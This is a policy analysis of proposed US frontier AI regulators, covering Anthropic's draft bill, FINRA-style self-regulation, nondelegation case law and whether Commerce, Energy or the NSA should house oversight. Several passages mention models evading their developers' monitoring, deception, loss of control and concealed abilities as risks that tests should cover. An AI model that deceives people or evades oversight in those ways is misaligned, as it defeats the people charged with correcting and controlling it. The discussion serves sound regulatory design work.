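In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The text never names the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a spokesperson confirmed the connection and said the bill represented the June framework (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The bill would have evaluators assess the models every 180 days. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade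 a federal court in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft gives the judge no instructions about the harm of leaving the model alone.

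The spokesperson was right that a lawsuit for each order was among the June options. But the June framework would also have let the agency reject an unqualified evaluator, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's own best measures. The draft removes the power to reject evaluators and overrides state laws without meeting that condition. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said the company will revise the wording on state law. Hashim attributes the changes to Anthropic protecting itself after the government treated it capriciously. This is a guess about motive, though it fits the changes well.

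### Does the case for an SRO hold up with a dozen members?

Thomas's case rests on speed, pay and expertise. FINRA can update a minor rule at once, whereas an ordinary agency often needs years. A private body can pay AI engineers the salaries they expect, which Congress does not allow for civil servants. Most people who know how these models behave work for the developers, who could lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages, but says it never has. That slightly overstates it, because several bank regulators are already funded by fees from banks and pay more than the standard federal scale, though far less than AI laboratories do.

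*Slaughter* makes independence another reason to choose a self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO's directors could stay in office under a new president and continue testing models and reporting what they found. But the president would control the supervisor, which must be able to overrule the SRO. The directors' job security would therefore protect the SRO's findings better than the final decision.

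The most serious practical problem with an industry-funded body is the small number of firms. FINRA can expel one of 3,000 brokerages with little public notice. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, including some of the richest companies in the world, and expelling one would be national news. The members would also know one another's interests very well. Thomas expects rivals to want each other inspected, since every rule burdens some firms more than others. This is plausible when one company can gain at another's expense, but not when they all gain from a lenient rule.

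FINRA's predecessor, the association that was supposed to police Nasdaq dealers, failed to stop a practice that benefited all of them. Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 economists noticed that dealers almost never quoted the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC afterwards required more outsiders on the boards of self-regulatory organizations. AI developers might similarly all prefer an easy test, even without conspiring.

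The Madoff fraud is a less clear lesson. Bernard Madoff ran his scheme for years from a firm overseen by FINRA and its predecessor, and FINRA later set up a whistleblower office. But the SEC, a government agency, also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. Thomas thinks a cheat could hide more easily among thousands of brokers than among a dozen AI companies. He is probably right about finding the company, but finding dangerous behaviour inside a known model is harder.

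Several complaints about how FINRA operates are still unresolved. Critics say it is too secretive and has a conflict of interest when it spends the fines it collects, and people under investigation lack some of the protections they would have against the government. Congress could write better rules for a new body on each of these points, but it would be harder to give that body the experience it needs. Stockbrokers' regulators have had nearly a century to learn what misconduct looks like, and FINRA mostly checks behaviour against rules that everybody understands. There isn't yet an agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe.

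An industry-funded body may also put the industry's concerns ahead of the public's. Tech Policy Press objected that with its FARO plan Google was "helping define what counts as an AI problem" as well as recommending rules. An agency can neglect the public too, but it has to answer to elected politicians and, in most cases, open its records on request. A private body has to do so only if the statute requires it.

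### Conditions for a sound design

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but they would change how the funding works. Two of them are former chief AI officials or advisers, one at the National Security Agency and the other at the government's standards institute. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. They argue that a majority of outsiders on the board doesn't fully solve this problem, because the outsiders' own interests can shift over time.

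One proposal would divide the work in three. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no industry money. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, for instance the defence research organisation RAND alongside a civil-liberties group. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement tying its funding of the body to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The body would begin by certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a test result goes out of date when the model changes. It would acknowledge that its early findings were provisional.

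This deals with the conflict of interest better than any of the company plans, but it leaves open where the neutral money would come from. If Congress provided it, the standard-setters would depend on annual appropriations, which industry funding was meant to avoid. A foundation could also fund them, but it could have commitments of its own.

The Cato Institute is more concerned about concentrated power than about funding. It argues that a single body that wrote the standards, inspected the companies, judged disputes and blocked releases would attract so much federal supervision that it would in effect become a government agency. Cato proposes that Congress instead charter several private evaluators, each covering one kind of risk and supervised by a department that already knows the field. The cybersecurity agency would supervise one and the Department of Health and Human Services another.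 CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for all the tests. The private evaluators could test, audit and make recommendations. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. The process would have fixed deadlines and a designated court for appeals.

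Dividing the work by risk suits a model built for one purpose, but a frontier model would have to go through every evaluator, and a danger that crossed the boundaries between them might not be covered by any. Loss of control is the obvious example, since no existing department regulates it. Dividing the powers instead is more convincing, and the courts have been moving towards a very similar arrangement.

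### The constitutional objection

The Constitution gives legislative and executive power to the government, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress can't simply hand either to a private party, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for all the others. Congress then passed a law that let producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission. Courts have accepted the SEC's use of self-regulatory organizations (SROs) for decades on much the same reasoning.

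Courts have considered how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator in cases about horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could approve or reject a rule but not rewrite it. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because it left the private body in charge. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change the rules, and the courts that reviewed the amended rule-making powers, including the Fifth Circuit, upheld them.

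The appeals courts then split over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FTC still had too little control over the racing authority's power to investigate, search, charge and punish people, because the FTC became involved only at the end, to review the penalty. The court contrasted this with the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself and even revoke FINRA's registration. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits disagreed, the Sixth because the FTC could use its rule-making power to limit the authority's enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of its new decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

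That decision concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private non-profit company to estimate how much it needs. The challengers argued that the company in effect set a tax. The justices disagreed, six to three. The company made projections and gave advice, but the FCC controlled it and had the power to decide. That was enough, even if the FCC usually accepted the company's figures. The ruling supports the legality of a private body that tests AI models and recommends action. It offers less support for one that imposes penalties, because the company had no power to discipline anyone.

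*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* is more relevant. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm in Utah, through a fast procedure that allowed the expulsion to take effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unlawful, because the firm might no longer exist by the time the SEC ruled, and the private body would in practice have made the final decision. The court let the proceeding continue. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader attack on the organisation, as the Washington Examiner piece notes. A developer that had to withdraw its main model for months might make the same complaint.

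The rules on appointments raise a separate difficulty. Anyone who holds a continuing federal office with significant authority must be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, though Congress can allow a few other ways of appointing lesser officers. In a July 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which litigates for free markets, argues that FINRA writes rules and enforces federal law with no officer appointed in any of these ways. It concludes that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

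The usual answer is that the appointments rules apply only to the government, and FINRA is private. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it for public purposes and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. On this view, FINRA falls outside the test because brokers founded its predecessor and no government official appoints its board. The *Alpine* majority did not decide the appointments question, though one judge would have ruled more broadly against FINRA.

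An AI body could easily fall on the wrong side of that line. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors, but if they counted as federal officers, Congress could not appoint them, and *Slaughter* would probably make them removable at will. Recognising an association that the industry already runs, as he proposed in April, would keep the body private, but the regulator would then start out under the companies' control, which is what its critics fear.

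### The supervision a lawful body would need

The supervisor would need the power to approve, reject or rewrite any rule the SRO proposed before it became binding. Technical updates to a test could perhaps take effect immediately, and the government would have a short period to reverse them, as with minor FINRA rules. Changes that determine which models may be released should wait for approval. The supervisor should also decide which companies have to join.

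The safest reading of *Alpine* is that no disciplinary order suspending a model or excluding a company should take effect until a government official has reviewed the evidence afresh. That delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so the statute could require the SRO to send its findings to the supervisor within hours and let the supervisor issue a temporary order itself, with quick review by a court. To satisfy a judge who reasoned as the Fifth Circuit did, the supervisor would also need power to direct or stop an investigation, bring its own cases, and withdraw the SRO's recognition if the SRO failed in its duties.

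Thomas would let only the board remove its own members. Securities law, by contrast, lets the SEC remove a self-regulatory organization's director for wilful violations, abuse of authority or an unjustified failure to enforce the rules. Copying this power would let a president put some pressure on the directors, though using it would require proving a case. Without it, the body would be harder to defend as subordinate to its government supervisor.

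Supervision takes skilled staff, because officials who could not repeat a model evaluation or find its flaws would have to approve whatever the SRO sent them. *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts may tolerate an agency that nearly always agrees with its private adviser, so long as it has the power to refuse, but that power is of little use if nobody in the agency knows when to use it. An SRO could take on some of the testing and drafting, but the government would still need a technically competent agency with its own access to the models and the authority to act on what it finds.

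## Why do the bills in Congress place the regulator in the Commerce Department?

The three most ambitious frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. So would a Senate bill from 2024 and the draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October. The department already employs the government's model testers and controls exports of advanced chips. But it also has a legal duty to help American industry grow, and the government has broken up at least two earlier regulators because they promoted an industry while policing it.

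### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has almost no regulatory power. NIST's AI guidelines were voluntary. The administration planned to handle mandatory reporting through another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule never took effect because it rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

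In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that week. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to evaluate foreign models. He also told it to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad, which made it an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

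More laboratories signed testing agreements in May 2026, but that summer CAISI lost its director, Chris Fall, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher whom the institute had hired in 2024. A testing office that depends on companies' consent needs staff whom the companies' researchers take seriously, so departures like these can harm it more than they would harm an agency with legal powers.

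CAISI has no statute of its own, so Lutnick could rename and redirect it without asking Congress, and a later secretary could close it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

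### Six designs for the office

In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King published a framework for overseeing extreme AI risks. They listed four options for who would do the oversight: an interagency coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. In December they and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that chose Commerce. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), expired with that Congress two weeks later, but it remains one of the most detailed designs for a regulator.

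The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary, whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm. The Under Secretary would have needed experience in national security, though not in AI. Eight other agencies and bureaus, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have run the test themselves and sent in the results, and the office could then have opened a review lasting up to 90 days. The Under Secretary could have prohibited a model's deployment after finding that its developer had not reduced those risks enough.

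The bill would have left what was then called the AI Safety Institute at NIST in a supporting role. NIST's director could have offered the new office technical help through the institute, but wouldn't have had to. The regulator and the government's best testers would therefore have worked for different bosses in the same department. The office also could not have required tests for any other kind of risk, so a model that tended to evade its developer's control might have passed.

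The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, built on CAISI instead. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center in law within 60 days and appoint its director within another three months, without a Senate vote. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's text on CAISI came from an older bipartisan bill. CAISI would have evaluated models and analysed private assessors' reports, while continuing to write voluntary standards and support NIST's information technology laboratory.

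Obernolte and Trahan then changed course. On July 23 they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described as part of the broader June framework. But the bill never mentions CAISI and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

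*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer texts that followed in November and December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy; and the MONITOR Act, a bill by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff. All three would have a Commerce regulator set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

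| Proposal | Office and head | Who examines the models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | AI Safety Review Office, under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary | Developers run the office's test and send in the results | The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI, under a director whom the Secretary appoints | CAISI and licensed private assessors | Penalties for refusing an assessor or withholding records, but no clear duty to act on the findings |
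| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints | Licensed private assessors | The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Office of AI Security | Private assessors | The government may block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | CAISI, with power to set requirements for developers | Government evaluators | The Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt |
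| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | New regulator in Commerce | Private assessors | Developers need approval before release |

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the development work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The government would use evaluators placed inside the companies to test models before developers deployed them, publicly or internally. Schiff's bill comes closest to ordinary licensing, because a developer would need approval for each model. Schiff's and Trahan's bills would both leave the testing to private assessors.

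If CAISI both tests models and regulates them, the officials who decide on a release will understand the tests, and the government won't need to recruit two teams of scarce experts. But companies have shown CAISI their models for two years knowing that it couldn't punish them. A developer may be less open with an evaluator who can block its next release, and may involve its lawyers earlier. Keeping the tester separate protects those relationships, but the regulator might not get help when it needs it. Congress could make that help more certain by requiring CAISI to test any model the regulator names, a requirement S. 5616 did not include.

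### An office in one line of the definitions

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates its regulator in item 21 of a list of definitions. The item gives the post's title and leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce. No other section establishes an office or describes its relationship to the rest of the department. The July text dropped the June draft's long section on CAISI's purposes and duties, along with its funding and special hiring rules.

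The omission matters because the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and another would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The largest task would be the third set, on private assessors, which would have to cover conflicts of interest, licence applications, the minimum content of an assessment, the grounds for revoking a licence, the use of expert panels and the secure handling of secret reports.

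The bill also requires the ordinary procedure for federal regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them in the final rule. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments. The White House normally reviews a significant rule twice, before the proposal and before the final version, and each review can take up to 90 days. Even an established agency would struggle to finish in 180 days, and the new Under Secretary would first have to find staff. S. 5616 allowed 180 days just to open its office and a year for the regulations.

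The rest of the law would take effect even if the government missed the deadline. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, whether or not the government had set minimum requirements. The first frameworks might then be as cursory as the one xAI publishes under California law, which is the problem federal rules were supposed to solve. Without licensing rules, developers would also have no licensed assessors to hire.

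The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, which is also unusual, since the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The arrangement is likely lawful, because the Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint lesser officers, and an Under Secretary who works under the Secretary's direction would probably qualify. The Secretary could fill the post on the day the bill became law, while confirmation often takes months. But confirmation is one of the few checks on the president's control that survived *Slaughter*. A hearing would let senators ask a nominee which risks justify stopping a release and whether the nominee has financial ties to any developer. Congress could keep this check and most of the speed by letting the Secretary name an acting head for a few months while the Senate considers a nominee.

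Trahan's November revision provides for an Office of AI Security, which gives the official an institution to run. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects, so they could have done little if the Commerce office had been slow or lenient. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three newer bills, including Trahan's revision, overrides stronger state laws. They also describe her revision as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The new office might therefore have less to write in its first months, but it would have a weaker basis for telling a developer that its precautions are inadequate. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

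Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, by contrast, would not start until 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That is a more realistic schedule for building a regulator, but Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait", given how fast AI is advancing. The Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but until the evaluators were in place, the evidence for one would have to come from voluntary tests, intelligence agencies or the developer itself. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said that they were working with the committees responsible.

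### The case for Commerce

Starting with CAISI would save time because it already has test methods, people who know how to use them and working agreements with most of the leading developers. A new body elsewhere would have to build all of this or persuade CAISI's staff to move. The staff departures of 2026 have weakened this argument, since the regulator wouldn't gain the expertise of people who have already left. The agreements would still help, because CAISI and the developers have worked out practical matters such as how to give testers access to an unreleased model without exposing its weights.

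The department can also act against companies. BIS licenses exports of advanced chips, investigates violations with its own agents and handles classified information about foreign buyers. It already decides whether a technology is too dangerous to sell to a particular customer, which is similar to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The office proposed in S. 5616 would have reviewed models and also set rules for how cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips check the identity of foreign customers. A regulator that knew who was buying large amounts of computing power could notice a developer that had failed to report itself.

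The Commerce Department has used export controls against an AI model once, in its June 2026 action against Anthropic. A regulator in the same department could at least ensure that such an order was based on a technical evaluation. If the regulator were elsewhere, Commerce could still restrict a model that the regulator had approved, so developers would have to satisfy both.

Congress's committee system probably plays a part as well. The Senate sent S. 5616 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). These committees oversee the Commerce Department or parts of it. A bill that gave the work to the intelligence agencies or the SEC would go to other committees, whose members may know less about AI and would have their own priorities. Legislators seldom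 give this as a reason for their choice, but sponsors have an incentive to keep a bill in a committee that is likely to support it.

Companies seem comfortable with placing the regulator in Commerce. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, noted that the company's draft would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. But a regulated company's support is weak evidence that a design is good, and critics of Commerce would take it as a warning.

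### A department that promotes the industry

By law, the Commerce Department must "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to run a programme promoting exports of American AI, including chips, models and applications. The next month the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, in a deal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped negotiate. If a regulator in the department suspended a leading American model, it could spoil a foreign sale that another part of the department had spent months arranging, and both offices would report to the same secretary.

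The June draft would have built this conflict into CAISI. The Secretary would have established the center for five purposes, including to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI systems and to "measure and mitigate national security risks". These two goals are often compatible, because customers adopt products they trust. But they conflict when a popular model does badly on a safety test shortly before its release, and the draft didn't specify which should then take priority.

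Commerce has faced a similar conflict before. Until the 1980s, the same part of the department promoted exports and restricted sensitive ones. Congress created a separate Under Secretary for export controls in 1985, and two years later the department moved the work into its own bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since then, BIS has refused many sales that the department's trade promoters would have welcomed, so a restrictive office can function within Commerce.

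How well the bureau functions is in dispute. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that the company's chips had reached China through an intermediary. Hashim and colleagues report that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The hearings have not established that a wish to promote chip sales weakened enforcement, and smuggling is hard to stop however the government is organised. Still, the bureau's record is the best available guide to how an AI regulator in the same department would behave.

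### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, the job of both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. The commission recognised early that these roles conflicted, and in 1961 it created a director of regulation who reported to the commissioners rather than to the general manager in charge of development.

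This internal separation left out safety research. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for studying accidents in existing ones, and by the late 1960s its priority was the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses. Engineers at the national laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors would work as planned, but they struggled to get experiments funded. Some described their doubts in public hearings that began in 1972. Until 1973, the commission also withheld a mid-1960s study of how much damage a severe accident could do.

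Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave the AEC's regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its other work to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. Distrust of the AEC was one reason. The 1973 oil crisis was another, because Congress wanted a single agency to develop every kind of energy and could hardly have that agency regulate one of them too.

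The split did not change attitudes at once, partly because most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived in the new agency. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety delays too much because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. In 2024 Congress made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to take account of the benefits of nuclear power. A pure safety regulator for AI could expect the same criticism, which would sometimes be justified.

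The AEC's experience is most useful as a warning about who controls the research. A Commerce official who wanted to protect AI exports could delay the money for a test of, say, whether models can evade their developers' monitoring, or keep the testers busy with foreign models, without overruling any test result. A bill could prevent this without creating a separate agency by giving the regulator control over its own testing budget and requiring it to publish a list of planned tests.

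### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the companies' rigs. Leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, so the government always had a strong financial reason to approve another well.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The following month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to be split into three parts, which all stayed in the Interior Department. One bureau took over leasing, another took over safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office collected the revenue.

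A national commission on the disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety regulation for years, and that the inspectors had too little money and training to keep up with deep-water drilling. Reorganisation alone could not solve this second problem. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the new safety bureau investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

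The bills that create a separate AI office in Commerce resemble this second break-up more than the first. Like the offshore safety bureau, an Under Secretary for AI Security would have one job but would answer to a secretary with several. The financial pressure would be weaker, since Commerce collects no royalties on AI models. The political pressure could be stronger, because presidents of both parties have treated leadership in AI as a national goal. The gap in knowledge between regulator and industry would be at least as wide, because frontier models change within months, while the drilling equipment that inspectors failed to keep up with changed over years.

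### Who makes the final decision

Both histories suggest that combining promotion with regulation does real harm, but that separating them helps less than supporters tend to hope. *Slaughter* has reduced the benefit further. In 1974 Congress could move nuclear safety to commissioners whom the president could not fire at will, but today the head of a separate AI agency would answer to the same president as the Secretary of Commerce. Separation would still help somewhat, because an official responsible only for safety has no export targets to meet, and Congress and the press are more likely to hear about a disagreement between two agencies than one that a secretary settles in private.

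For a regulator inside Commerce, the conflict is sharpest at the level of the Secretary, who has a duty to promote the industry. Under S. 5616, a developer whose model the Under Secretary had prohibited could ask the Secretary to reverse the decision, but nobody could ask the Secretary to reconsider a model that the Under Secretary had allowed. The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI draft go further and give the emergency powers directly to the Secretary. A separate office below the Secretary does little good if its head finds a serious danger and the Secretary declines to sign the order.

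Congress has reasons to involve the Secretary, since suspending a major model could disrupt thousands of businesses and a cabinet member can consult the president and the intelligence agencies within hours. But Congress could let the Under Secretary issue a short emergency order alone, and require the Secretary to give written reasons for cancelling it or for refusing a longer suspension that the Under Secretary recommended. The Secretary could send the full reasons to the congressional committees and publish them with the secret parts removed. The Secretary would still make the final decision, but people outside the department would know if the Secretary put the industry's interests ahead of a safety finding.

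## What would the Energy Department, the security agencies or the SEC offer instead?

Moving the regulator out of Commerce would take it away from a secretary whose job includes promoting American industry. Every other candidate has a conflict of its own, but also has something Commerce lacks. The comparison depends on technical staff, secure computers and rooms for classified work, legal power over companies, other missions that might get in the way of safety, and openness to public scrutiny.

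### The Energy Department

The main proposal for the Energy Department is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to take part, even if it had only taken steps to begin training, and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

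The Energy Department would offer classified tests, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as expert as a sophisticated enemy. It would look for weapons risks, deception, loss of control, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A weapons laboratory has no special knowledge of the job market, so the department would need outside help with some of this.

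A developer could release a model that did badly in the tests, because the ban applies only to developers that don't take part. Even so, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", since developers would have to supply information or pay penalties, and predicts that it will grow into active regulation. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money.

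Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal evidently want the department to collect evidence before Congress decides on a regulator. That order makes sense, though a year is a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

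The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Energy Department's main advantage is its 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, maintain the designs of the country's nuclear weapons. Because the United States no longer tests these weapons by exploding them, the laboratories simulate the explosions on some of the world's fastest computers. They therefore already have large computers approved for classified work and scientists cleared to use them. Several laboratories also study dangerous pathogens.

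The Energy Department is almost impossible to replace for nuclear risks. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A developer's ordinary staff therefore can't properly check whether a model's answers about bombs are correct, and Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency on such tests since 2024. But people can be experts in supercomputers and physics without knowing how to tell whether a language model is concealing an ability, and CAISI has more practice at testing frontier models.

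The Energy Department has fewer relevant legal powers than Commerce. It sets efficiency standards for appliances and controls some transfers of civilian nuclear technology abroad, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors. A law that let the department block an AI model's release would give it unfamiliar work.

The Energy Department also promotes AI at least as actively as Commerce does. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill that did not pass, would have created a programme to promote AI in the department's work. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, give the department "a leading role to play in making the most of the potential" of the technology. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build a national AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, and AI developers agreed to help. The department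 has also offered federal land for data centres. If one of its laboratories found a serious danger in a model, other scientists there might be relying on that model for their research.

The Energy Department's record of overseeing itself is discouraging. For decades it oversaw safety and pollution control at its own weapons plants, mostly in secret. In 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Secrecy could hide problems with AI too. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the department would send test reports to developers and its yearly plan to Congress, but it would not have to publish either.

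The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines, is a useful model for an AI regulator in any department. Although it formally belongs to the Energy Department, the Secretary can't direct its staff or overturn its decisions. The Secretary can propose a rule and set a deadline, but the commission decides. Since *Slaughter*, the president can presumably dismiss the commissioners at will. Still, a similar commission inside Commerce could suspend an AI model without first persuading a secretary who also promotes American AI exports.

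### The National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA, part of the Defense Department, check models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on September 18, 2026. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, and the agency would assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills mentions no test for loss of control and no power to block a release.

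Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he had welcomed the June order but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". His bill would turn the NSA's existing role in voluntary reviews into a legal right to inspect.

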